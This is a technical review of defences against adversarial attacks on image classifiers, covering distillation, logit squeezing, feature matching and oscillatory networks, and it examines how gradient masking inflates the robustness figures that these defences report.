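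Such large logits saturate the softmax, so it gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1 and hardly responds to small changes. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit gap has magnitude 1/(1 + *e*^gap), which is the wrong class's probability. If the right class leads by 1 in the scaled logits *z*/*T*, it leads by *T* at temperature 1. The last column below gives the slope of the loss with respect to the scaled gap, which is *T* times the wrong class's probability.

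| Training temperature | Logit gap at temperature 1 | Wrong class's probability | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴² |

At temperature 20, PGD can in principle still use the gradient, because it needs only the sign, but rounding can interfere. The 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the right class's probability rounds to exactly 1, and a program that computes that class's part of the gradient as *p_y* − 1 gets zero.

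At temperature 100, the wrong class's probability and the slope are both too small for 32-bit arithmetic to hold at full precision. Some hardware replaces such numbers with zero. On other hardware, the probability rounds to zero if the scaled gap is 1.04 instead of 1. The gradient is then zero and has no sign, so PGD stays where it started and the image counts as correctly classified.

None of this makes the network more robust, because rescaling the logits changes no predicted label. Saturation can also occur without a change of temperature if training makes a network confident enough, which can happen when it is trained on images rebuilt from a robust network's features.

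### A loss that restores the gradient

Carlini and Wagner first repaired the attack that Papernot and colleagues had used. They divided the logits by *T* before the softmax, took the gradient of the resulting probabilities, and slightly changed the rule for choosing pixels. On an MNIST network distilled at temperature 100, the repaired attack produced the intended wrong label for 96.4% of images, compared with 0.45% for the original attack. It changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an undistilled network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. The comparison shows no sign that distillation helps, but it does not prove that distillation makes a network weaker, because Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

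Their next paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), removed the softmax from the attack altogether. To make the network choose a target class *t*, the attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant times

$$f(x')=\max\left(\max_{i\ne t} z_i(x')-z_t(x'),\;-\kappa\right)$$

The inner difference is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target class's logit. Its slope does not shrink when the difference is large, so the attack has a strong gradient at temperature 100 in the example above. The parameter κ sets how far the target's logit must exceed the others before the attack stops increasing the gap.

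Carlini and Wagner built an attack for each of three distance measures. All three attacks succeeded on 100% of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images against networks distilled at temperature 100. The table gives the average perturbation needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Measure | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
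|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Euclidean distance | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to any value | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value. Two of the CIFAR-10 distances nearly doubled, so the defence may have had a small effect there, but a change of 0.023 is about 6/255, still within the usual budget of 8/255. On MNIST they also varied the temperature from 1 to 100. Changing it had no effect on the average Euclidean distance (the correlation was −0.05), although the older attack failed more often as the temperature rose.

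In a second test, Carlini and Wagner used no gradients from the distilled network. They computed adversarial samples on an ordinary MNIST network and tried them on the distilled one. Setting κ to 40 made the ordinary network misclassify the samples with high confidence, and practically all of them transferred to the distilled network. A κ of about 20 was enough for transfer between two ordinary networks.

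Dividing the logits by *T* was not enough to make the single-step fast gradient sign method work against distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later reported that much simpler attacks than theirs, including a targeted gradient-sign method, could also get past the defence. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Papernot and colleagues had published an extension that addressed the numerical instabilities. The survey also notes that the original defence can count as gradient masking.

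Saturation is the easiest form of gradient masking to rule out, because attacks on differences between logits avoid it, as does AutoAttack's DLR loss.

### Making the logits small instead

Defensive distillation made the logits very large. Several later defences made them small, and they needed even less computation because they had no teacher.

Label smoothing trains a network on less certain targets than the usual 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) uses a parameter α to move the target towards equal probabilities for all classes. With ten classes and an α of 0.95, the right class gets a target of 0.145 and each other class 0.095. The network matches this target when the right class's logit exceeds each of the others by only 0.42.

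*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) introduced two other methods, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing. Clean logit pairing penalises the distance between the logits of two randomly chosen training images. Unlike the matching losses discussed earlier, it usually compares images from different classes, which should have different logits. Kannan and colleagues included it only as a control experiment and were surprised by its high robust accuracy. Since the penalty conflicts with the classification loss, they suspected that training was balancing the two by keeping all the logits small. They therefore tried logit squeezing, which penalises the size of the logits directly.

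Small logits alone cannot help, for the same reason that large ones cannot. Shafahi and colleagues describe the trade-off with a linear approximation. The perturbation needed to move an image from class *y* to class *j* is about

$$\varepsilon_L=\frac{z_y-z_j}{\lVert\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_j\rVert_1}$$

They found that adversarial training reduces both the gap in the numerator and the gradient term in the denominator, but reduces the gradient term by much more. They hoped that reducing the gap directly would have the same effect. For this to work, the gradient term has to fall a long way. In the earlier example, an attack of 8/255 was just enough to erase a gap of 4.8, and the gradient term was about 154. If label smoothing cuts the gap to 0.42, the gradient term must drop to about 13 for the network to be as robust as before.

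In practice it dropped far enough only when Gaussian noise was also added to the training images. On MNIST with a per-pixel budget of 0.3, a network trained with label smoothing alone had 0.00% accuracy under 40-step PGD, and one trained with noise alone had about 12%. Combining the two gave 76.81%, compared with 93.20% for adversarial training.

But the approximation uses the gradient at the clean image. If training flattens the network only very close to each image, *ε_L* will be large even though an attack that moves slightly further away succeeds. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) relies on a similar approximation and claims an improvement "at least against gradient-based attack methods".

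### The accuracies first reported

Kannan and colleagues reported 86.4% accuracy under PGD for logit squeezing on MNIST, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, clean logit pairing reached 39.1% and adversarial training 44.4% under a ten-step attack with a budget of 12/255. These methods add almost nothing to the training time, so results this close to adversarial training made them attractive. On ImageNet, however, label smoothing kept only 1.6% accuracy under attack.

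Shafahi and colleagues used much stronger settings on CIFAR-10 and reported better results than adversarial training at the usual budget of 8/255. A large network trained with logit squeezing and noise had 90.49% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 52.30% under 20-step PGD on the cross-entropy loss and 49.73% when the attack used differences between logits. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had about three points lower clean accuracy, and its accuracy under the same two attacks was 45.84% and 46.90%. The squeezed network took about a quarter as many passes to train.

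Some of their figures already suggested masking. One label-smoothed network kept 53.93% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 40.68% under the logit attack, a 13-point difference due only to the choice of loss. The squeezed network's accuracy also kept falling as the logit attack took more steps, from 49.73% at 20 steps to 42.36% at 100 and 40.94% at 1,000. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged that at 1,000 steps it was less robust than the adversarially trained network.

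The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes. Increasing the attack from 7 to 200 PGD steps reduced a squeezed network's accuracy from 37.08% to 26.00%, and an adversarially trained network's only from 20.08% to 16.50%. The squeezed network was still more accurate, but the other had been trained on a weak two-step attack, and its training took 34.3 hours, not much longer than the squeezed network's 28.8.

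Shafahi and colleagues argued that the gradients were not masked, because an attack with an unlimited budget reduced accuracy to zero and plots of the loss around eight test images looked smooth. Neither check is strong. An unlimited attack can succeed even if the gradients are misleading close to the image, where the threat model applies, and eight images is a small sample. The researchers also tried nine random restarts with the cross-entropy loss, but their longest attacks used the logit loss without those restarts.

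### What more steps and restarts left

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained networks with the methods of Kannan and colleagues, who had not released their own. Mosbach's group searched for the best step size and number of steps for PGD, then repeated the attack from many random starting points. They counted an image as correctly classified only if every attempt failed.

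The table shows accuracy on 1,000 test images. The budget is 0.3 for MNIST and 16/255 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 budget is twice the usual one, which is why even the adversarially trained networks do badly.

| Training method | Default PGD | More and larger steps | The same with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
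| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

Among the CIFAR-10 networks that Mosbach and colleagues tested, logit squeezing had the best result under the default attack, but under the strongest attack it did worse than every network trained with adversarial samples.

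Unlike with saturation, the gradients here are large enough to use, but the loss around an image has many local maxima, and PGD gets stuck on one before it reaches a misclassification. Larger steps can carry the attack past a small bump, and restarts let it try from new starting points. If only one starting point in a thousand leads to an adversarial sample, a single run will almost certainly miss it, but 10,000 restarts (the number used on MNIST) will find one with more than 99.99% probability. Mosbach and colleagues found that only a few starting points worked for some images.

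SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, left the squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy, more than ten times what remained after the restarts. Surviving one such attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence's gradients are sound.

These tests did not include the larger CIFAR-10 networks of Shafahi and colleagues, whose true robust accuracy at 8/255 remains uncertain. The best available upper bound is the 40.94% that Shafahi and colleagues reported. Although their test was weaker than AutoAttack, this figure is below the 44.04% that the network of Mądry and colleagues scored under AutoAttack.

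*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that label-smoothed networks also break when attacks use larger steps, restarts or different starting points, and concluded that the method gives no real or stable robustness. Label smoothing can also make adversarial training look more effective than it is. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately combined heavy label smoothing with single-step adversarial training, and the resulting network's high measured robustness came largely from masking.

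### Adversarial logit pairing keeps some robustness

Adversarial logit pairing, the variant that performed best, matches the logits of a clean image with those of its adversarial counterpart. It was the main proposal of Kannan and colleagues, and it needs a full attack at every training step. They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255, compared with 3.9% for their version of adversarial training. Their attacks took at most ten steps.

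Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps against the released network. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong label for 98.6% of images. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased networks. Engstrom and colleagues also pointed to a weakness in the released version's loss, which trains the classifier to label clean images correctly but, unlike standard adversarial training, uses attacked images only in the matching term.

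Logit pairing held up better on smaller images. Mosbach and colleagues found that it kept 88.9% accuracy on MNIST and 10.7% on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attacks, compared with 88.2% and 7.3% for networks trained on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images without pairing. When all the training images were adversarial, adding the pairing term slightly reduced robustness on both datasets. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether the gains were real or came from a more distorted loss surface. TRADES, a related method that compares softmax outputs instead of logits, has since outperformed logit pairing, according to *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020).

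### Temperature in recent work

*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports that robustness rises with temperature, while clean accuracy falls slightly. The experiment, which the paper calls preliminary, does not show that temperature can replace adversarial training on images, because the network also trains on adversarial images and the temperature applies only to the loss on clean ones.

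*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) claims more broadly that training text classifiers at a higher temperature generally improves their resistance to attack. It uses a fixed temperature of 10 and finds a slight reversal at 20 on one dataset. Unlike PGD, text attacks cannot make tiny changes to the input. But a saturated softmax would also hinder a text attack that chooses words by how much they change the output probabilities, so the result would be more convincing if it held when the attacker used the logits.

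## Matching features between views of a clean image

A loss that matches the features of each clean image with those of an altered copy can change a network's decisions, which rescaling the logits cannot do. It needs neither adversarial samples nor a robust teacher. Methods of this kind have robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 ranging from almost zero to 76.63%. The highest figure exceeds every result on RobustBench, and it is also the one that most needs a stronger test.

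### A coarse copy of the image

A colour value has eight bits, worth 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. An attack that changes the value by at most 8 mostly affects the smaller bits. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (Addepalli, B.S. and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains networks to give nearly the same output for an image and for a coarse copy without its small bits. The method is called bit plane feature consistency, although it matches logits rather than earlier features.

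On CIFAR-10, making the copy takes four operations on each colour value:

1. Add random noise between −8 and 8.
2. Round down to a multiple of 32, which sets the last five bits to zero.
3. Add 16, which moves the value to the middle of its interval.
4. Clip the result to the range from 0 to 255.

A value of 112 never changes. A value of 100 becomes 112 three times out of four, and 80 otherwise. Without the noise, the neighbouring values 95 and 96 would always become 80 and 112, and the copy would contain an edge that the image lacks. The copy can differ from the image by up to 24 in a single value, three times the attacker's budget.

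The loss is cross-entropy on the clean image plus the squared distance between the two sets of logits:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p_y(x)+\lambda\,\lVert z(x)-z(q(x))\rVert_2^2$$

Here *q*(*x*) is the coarse copy. The weight λ starts at 1, and Addepalli and colleagues multiply it by 9 every 25 epochs, so it is 729 for the last quarter of training. They argue that lowering this loss lowers the network's local Lipschitz constant. That is true along the line from each image to its copy, but an attacker can perturb the image in any other direction, so the argument doesn't guarantee robustness.

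The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the usual budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 39.6 |
| Matching with coarse copies | 82.4% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 69.4 |
| Regularised single-step adversarial training | 82.3% | 46.2% | 45.8% | 127.2 |
| PGD adversarial training | 82.7% | 47.4% | 47.0% | 257.8 |

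The 34.4% holds up much better than the early figures for logit squeezing did. On 1,000 test images, repeating a 50-step attack from 1,000 random starting points lowered accuracy only from 35.6% to 34.9%. Accuracy was 80.15% on adversarial samples computed on an ordinary ResNet-18, so knowing the defended network helps an attacker greatly, as expected. Addepalli and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks that raised the matching loss or favoured images with small low bits, and the lowest accuracy they found was 34.41%.

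One group of those adaptive results looks wrong. When the attack maximises the matching loss alone, scaling that loss by a constant should make no difference, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. But the accuracies listed for different constants range from 34.41% to 59.16%, so some rows are probably mislabelled. This doesn't affect the upper bound.

The method appears to have no published AutoAttack result. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the adversarially trained networks of Mądry et al. and Wong et al., they measured robust accuracy about three points lower than the original papers had reported. A similar drop would put matching with coarse copies near 31%.

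Most of this robustness doesn't depend on quantisation. When Addepalli and colleagues replaced the coarse copy with an image that had uniform noise of up to 8/255 added, the network still had 31.9% accuracy under the 1,000-step attack. This version is stability training with a heavy weight on matching, and adding quantisation improved its accuracy by only 2.5 points. Quantisation without the random noise gave 30.1%, slightly worse than noise alone.

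The choice of distance had a larger effect, but single runs of PGD favoured the wrong one. Replacing the squared distance between logits with the sum of absolute differences raised clean accuracy to 92.1% and accuracy under seven-step PGD from 41.7% to 57.1%. The new version was still ahead after 1,000 steps, with 35.9%. But on 1,000 images, 100 random restarts of a 500-step attack cut its accuracy from 37.5% to 24.8%, and Addepalli and colleagues concluded that the new version was masking gradients.

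Raising λ faster improves robustness but sharply lowers clean accuracy. Multiplying it by 15 at each stage gave 40.6% accuracy under attack and 75.28% clean accuracy, and still faster increases lowered clean accuracy to about 70% with no further gain in robustness. On ImageNet, the method kept 32.91% accuracy under a 20-step targeted attack, compared with 43.43% for adversarial training.

Single-step adversarial training took 1.8 times as long per epoch as the matching method but kept 11 points more accuracy under attack at the same clean accuracy, which is discouraging for anyone building a robust model. The matching method is more interesting as evidence that altered copies of clean images can give an ordinary network some real robustness.

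### Pushing the classes apart

Features can also be matched across different images of the same class. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, reasoned that an attack succeeds by moving an image's features into another class's region, and tried to put those regions far apart. Their prototype conformity loss gives each class a learned centre *w*. For an image with features *f* and true class *y*, among *k* classes, the loss is

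$$\mathcal{L}_{PC}=\lVert f-w_y\rVert_2-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq y}\Big(\lVert f-w_j\rVert_2+\lVert w_y-w_j\rVert_2\Big)$$

Lowering this loss moves the features closer to their own centre and away from the other centres, and also moves the centres apart. Mustafa and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet with cross-entropy for 200 epochs, then added this loss for another 300. They applied it at several depths, through small side branches that reduce the number of feature dimensions.

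They state a version of the margin bound for features. If no allowed perturbation can move an image's features by more than *r*, a gap of more than 2*r* between the classes guarantees robustness. But the loss acts only on the gap and does not limit *r*. For example, if two classes have centres 10 apart and an image's features lie between them, 1 from its own centre and 9 from the other, the loss is 1 − (9 + 10), or −18. Multiplying all the features and centres by 10 lowers the loss to −180, but an attack then also moves the features ten times as far, so the network is no harder to fool.

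The paper's main CIFAR-10 result is 46.7% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255. Croce and Hein list 32.32% as the reported accuracy of the network they tested, so the two figures must come from different networks or attacks. In their test, AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 0.28%.

| Attack on the class-separation network | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 89.16% |
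| Square Attack | 33.91% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | 8.16% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR loss | 1.13% |
| FAB | 0.71% |
| All four combined | 0.28% |

On its own, Square Attack would have seemed to confirm the reported accuracy almost exactly.

### Predicting one view from another

Self-supervised learning trains an encoder on images without labels, often by making the features of one view predictable from another. In SimSiam, a popular version, the encoder computes features *z*₁ and *z*₂ for two randomly altered copies of an image. A small predictor network then turns each set of features into a guess *h* at the other, and training minimises

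$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\cos(h_1,\bar z_2)+\cos(h_2,\bar z_1)\big]$$

The bars mark features that are treated as constants when computing gradients. This helps prevent collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same features. BYOL takes the target features from a second encoder, whose weights are a running average of the first encoder's weights. DINO also uses a running average as its teacher but matches softened output probabilities, which makes it a form of self-distillation. To get a classifier, one usually replaces the predictor with a classification layer and trains on labelled images.

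There is little reason to expect matching features between views of a clean image to make a model robust. The views are usually crops, flips and colour changes, which do little to limit how strongly the model responds to faint patterns. The matching loss is then normally dropped when the model is trained on labels.

In the available tests, ordinary networks pretrained on views of clean images had almost no adversarial robustness. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, pretrained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR, a related method that also pushes the features of different images apart. After training on CIFAR-10, it had 94.41% clean accuracy and 0.00% under AutoAttack. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, pretrained a ResNet-50 to predict views and got 0.17%, compared with 0.31% without the pretraining. Neither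 test included DINO, which uses similar crops and colour changes. Self-supervised pretraining has helped robustness in earlier work, but Habibi and colleagues describe it as mainly a preparation for adversarial training.

### Neurons that rotate

View prediction had a very different effect when Habibi and colleagues applied it to AKOrN, the network that Miyato and colleagues had introduced. AKOrN replaces ordinary units with oscillators that influence one another. It builds on the Kuramoto model from physics, in which each oscillator has an angle θ that changes at the rate

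$$\dot\theta_i=\omega_i+\sum_j J_{ij}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)$$

Here ω is the oscillator's own speed. Two oscillators tend to align if their coupling *J* is positive, and to point in opposite directions if it is negative.

AKOrN turns the angle into a vector *x* of length 1 with *N* dimensions. When *N* is 2, the vector is a point on a circle and the angle describes it completely. Each update has the form

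$$\Delta x_i=\Omega_i x_i+\mathrm{Proj}_{x_i}\Big(c_i+\sum_j J_{ij}x_j\Big),\qquad x_i\leftarrow\frac{x_i+\gamma\,\Delta x_i}{\lVert x_i+\gamma\,\Delta x_i\rVert_2}$$

The matrix Ω rotates the oscillator at its own rate, *c* is an input computed from the image, and γ is the step size. In the versions with the best robustness results, the sum over the other oscillators is a convolution, so each oscillator responds mainly to its neighbours. The projection keeps only the part of the combined force at right angles to *x*. For example, suppose a force of (0.5, 1) acts on an oscillator at (1, 0) that has no rotation of its own, and γ is 0.5. The projection leaves (0, 1), the step moves the oscillator to (1, 0.5), and dividing by the length gives about (0.89, 0.45), a turn of about 27 degrees.

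After a few updates, a readout stage computes the lengths of weighted sums of the oscillators. These lengths stay the same if all the oscillators rotate together, so the readout depends only on their relative directions. The result becomes the input *c* for the next layer. The CIFAR-10 networks have three such layers, and their oscillators can start in random directions.

Miyato and colleagues reported 58.91% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with gradients averaged over the random starts, for a convolutional AKOrN trained only on clean images and ordinary augmented copies. A version with an attention layer had 51.56%, and a similar network that repeated ordinary convolutions instead of updating oscillators had 0.00%. Tolerance to noise doesn't seem to fully explain the effect, since two ResNets trained on images with Gaussian noise had 22.3% and 25.5% robust accuracy, while an AKOrN with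 about the same clean accuracy had 64.9%.

### Oscillatory Predictive Learning

Habibi and colleagues call their combination Oscillatory Predictive Learning. It pretrains an AKOrN encoder on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images with a method called X-PhiNet, then trains the encoder and a classification layer on the labels with cross-entropy.

X-PhiNet uses two matching losses. One is the cosine loss of SimSiam, which compares the two altered copies with each other. The other compares each copy with the unaltered image:

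$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\lVert u_1-\bar z\rVert_2^2+\lVert u_2-\bar z\rVert_2^2\big]$$

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are a second predictor's outputs for the two copies, and *z̄* denotes the features that a slow encoder computes from the original. This term also constrains the features' lengths, which the cosine loss does not. At each step, the slow encoder's weights become 99% of their old value plus 1% of the main encoder's. The slow encoder is then used in the labelled stage.

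The oscillators start in random directions, so the same image can produce different outputs on different runs. Habibi and colleagues therefore used AutoAttack-rand, a version of AutoAttack for randomised classifiers. It averages 20 gradients at every step but includes only two attacks, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and Auto-PGD with the untargeted DLR loss.

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack-rand |
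|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.17% | 0.31% |
| ResNet-50 with view prediction | 82.04% | 0.17% |
| AKOrN | 84.99% | 64.98% |
| AKOrN with view prediction | 86.81% | 76.63% |

The last robust accuracy is a mean over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points. On CIFAR-100 the method reached 50.44%. Training took about 4 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, 358 times fewer than training the leading network of Bartoldson and colleagues.

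View prediction therefore added 11.65 points to AKOrN but nothing to the ResNet. The gain depends on the matching method. In preliminary runs with 400 epochs of pretraining, SimSiam brought AKOrN to 74.80%, but BYOL left it at 46.15%, far below AKOrN without any pretraining. X-PhiNet also raised AKOrN's average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with 15 kinds of ordinary corruption such as blur and fog, from 80.69% to 82.61%, with a gain on every kind. These corruptions involve no attacker, so masking cannot be the only source of the benefit.

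### Testing the 76.63%

The most worrying result comes from a transfer attack. Adversarial samples computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced the accuracy of Oscillatory Predictive Learning to 70.59%, six points lower than attacks with full knowledge of the network did. Samples computed on an undefended network normally do little harm to a robust one. When Addepalli and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on seven-step PGD samples from an ordinary ResNet-18, its accuracy was 81.22%, barely below its clean accuracy, while a direct attack reduced it to 47.0%.

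If an attack using the ResNet's gradients finds adversarial samples that an attack using the network's own gradients misses, something is obstructing the direct attack. The tested network's true robust accuracy is at most 70.59%. If the direct and transfer attacks broke entirely different images, combining them could lower the figure to about 60%. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that 76.63% is not a worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it.

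They also ran Square Attack, which left 81.81% accuracy. They take this as a sign of sound gradients, since the gradient attacks did more damage. But Square is especially weak against randomised classifiers, where noise in the scores hides whether a change to the image has helped. Croce and Hein adapted Square to average 20 runs, yet a randomised network with 82.39% clean accuracy still kept 78.61% under it, while the full test left 45.56%. The gradient attacks did more damage than Square in that case too, so the same comparison would have been just as reassuring.

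Accuracy under PGD fell from 79.80% with ten steps to 76.10% with 100 steps and five restarts. Habibi and colleagues interpret this steady decline as evidence that the gradients are informative. It shows that the attack still finds more adversarial samples when given extra steps, but networks trained with logit squeezing showed the same pattern.

AutoAttack-rand also lacks the targeted attacks that account for much of the standard version's strength. This matters little for sound networks. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 68.23% accuracy under untargeted DLR and 67.29% under the targeted version. The gap can be large for less sound networks, and one in Croce and Hein's tests fell from 48.41% to 35.93%. Targeted attacks take far longer, particularly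 when each step needs 20 gradients. Al-Najjar and Jelasity's improved untargeted attack, which starts with cross-entropy and then switches to DLR, left the same CIFAR-10 network with 67.44% accuracy in about a seventh of the time, so adding it to AutoAttack-rand would be practical.

The result may also be difficult to reproduce. In the hyperparameter sweep, two runs with identical listed settings have robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%, and Habibi and colleagues do not explain the difference. The length of pretraining is also unclear, because the main description gives 400 epochs and an appendix gives 700. The main network's reported clean accuracy of 86.81% matches that of a 700-epoch run in the sweep, whereas a 400-epoch run with the default settings reached 87.20% clean and 74.20% robust accuracy.

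### Why two dimensions and not four

When the oscillators have four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rises to 92.06% but robust accuracy drops to 0.03%. Miyato and colleagues had already seen this in 2024, when the four-dimensional version of their network with attention had 93.51% clean accuracy and 0.00% under attack. Removing the projection from the update also lowers robust accuracy, from 64.9% to 0.1%.

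Habibi and colleagues conjecture that two-dimensional oscillators are coupled too tightly for individual features to shift in the direction an attack requires, and that four dimensions would let the perturbation act at right angles to the directions on which the oscillators agree. They say they have no theory that predicts which settings will be robust. Miyato and colleagues also describe the two-dimensional version as strongly regularised and call for further analysis.

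The geometry of the update suggests a less favourable explanation. On a circle, an oscillator can turn only clockwise or anticlockwise. If *s* is the total sideways force, including the oscillator's own rotation, one update turns it by

$$\arctan(\gamma s)$$

which never exceeds 90 degrees. When γ*s* is 20 the turn is 87.1 degrees, and doubling the force adds only 1.4 degrees. Reversing the force, however, sends the oscillator to almost the opposite side of the circle. Under strong forces it therefore behaves like a switch, and the gradient on either side reveals little about what happens when the switch flips.

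Both changes that destroy the robustness would also remove the switch. In four dimensions, a strong force can turn an oscillator in a continuous range of directions. Without the projection, the oscillator ends up pointing along the force. In both cases the output follows the force smoothly, which gives gradient attacks a usable gradient.

This explanation also fits the transfer result, but it applies only if the forces in trained networks are large compared with 1/γ, which would be easy to measure. There is some evidence against it. Averaging over random starting directions should smooth out part of the switching. Miyato and colleagues also describe the adversarial images they made with a budget of 64/255 as interpretable, which suggests that the gradients contain real information about the classes.

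Gradient attacks have overstated the robustness of a similar design before. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized Neural ODE Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, replaced the first layer of a ResNet with a provably stable dynamical system. Ordinary training gave it 91.57% clean accuracy and 62.35% under 20-step PGD, well above an adversarially trained ResNet. They traced the robustness mainly to the numerical solver, which masked the gradients by adjusting its step size to the input. An attack on logit differences and the gradient-free SPSA both succeeded despite the masking. AKOrN takes a fixed number of steps, so it can't mask gradients this way, but the case shows that a model with stable dynamics can appear more robust under PGD than it is.

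No independent group appears to have published a stronger attack on AKOrN or on Oscillatory Predictive Learning. The AKOrN baseline of Habibi and colleagues comes closest to an outside check. Its 64.98% agrees with the 64.9% of Miyato and colleagues, but the attack was much the same. Habibi and colleagues also trained a version whose oscillators start in fixed directions. It scored 76.81%, so randomness is not the main source of the high score. Running standard AutoAttack, with its targeted attacks and FAB, directly on that version would be a simple and more demanding test.

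## Where in the frequency spectrum adversarial perturbations lie

Some defences use blurred or low-pass-filtered copies of clean images as their views. They are based on the assumption that attacks work mainly through high spatial frequencies, the fine detail that people barely use to recognise objects. If so, a network that ignored fine detail would resist most attacks and lose little accuracy.

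This assumption combines three claims: that standard attacks put most of their energy into high frequencies, that networks are most sensitive to high frequencies, and that attackers could not succeed without them. The evidence for the first two is mixed and varies with the dataset and the network. The third claim is the one that matters for security, and in most tests attackers can succeed using low frequencies alone.

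### The Fourier transform of an image

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each a pattern of evenly spaced light and dark stripes. For example, a row of four pixels with the values 10, 14, 10 and 14 is a constant 12 plus the fastest possible wave, −2, 2, −2, 2. For one colour channel of an image with *n* by *n* pixels, the transform is

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{a=0}^{n-1}\sum_{b=0}^{n-1}x(a,b)\,e^{-2\pi i(ua+vb)/n}$$

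Here *a* and *b* are a pixel's row and column, and *u* and *v* count the cycles a wave completes down and across the image. Each *F*(*u*, *v*) is a complex number whose magnitude gives the wave's strength and whose angle (the phase) gives the position of its stripes. The transform loses no information, so its inverse rebuilds the image exactly.

On a grid with *u* = *v* = 0 at its centre, a circle around the centre separates low frequencies from high ones. A low-pass filter of radius *r* keeps the waves with √(*u*² + *v*²) ≤ *r*, sets the others to zero and transforms the result back into an image. Each colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 coefficients. A radius of 4 keeps 49 of them, and a radius of 12 keeps 441. Some studies instead use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which works similarly but needs no complex numbers.

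Most of the frequency grid lies far from its centre, so a perturbation with its energy spread evenly over all frequencies has 57% of that energy outside radius 12. Photographs have most of their energy near the centre, at low frequencies. A perturbation can therefore be "high-frequency" compared with a photograph and still contain plenty of low-frequency energy.

### Why the three claims differ

In a simple example, an image contains one unit of a low-frequency wave and none of a high-frequency wave. A linear classifier gives it the score *a* + 3*b*, where *a* is the amount of the low-frequency wave and *b* the amount of the high-frequency wave, and a positive score means the right class. The image scores 1, so the label flips if an attacker lowers the score by more than 1. The attacker may change the two amounts by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.2.

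| Attack | Energy in the high wave | Fall in score | Fall in score behind a low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the gradient | 90% | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| Low wave only | 0% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The default attack puts 90% of its energy into the high-frequency wave, and the classifier is three times as sensitive to that wave as to the low-frequency one. A low-pass filter stops the default attack completely, but an attacker who uses only the low-frequency wave succeeds with or without the filter.

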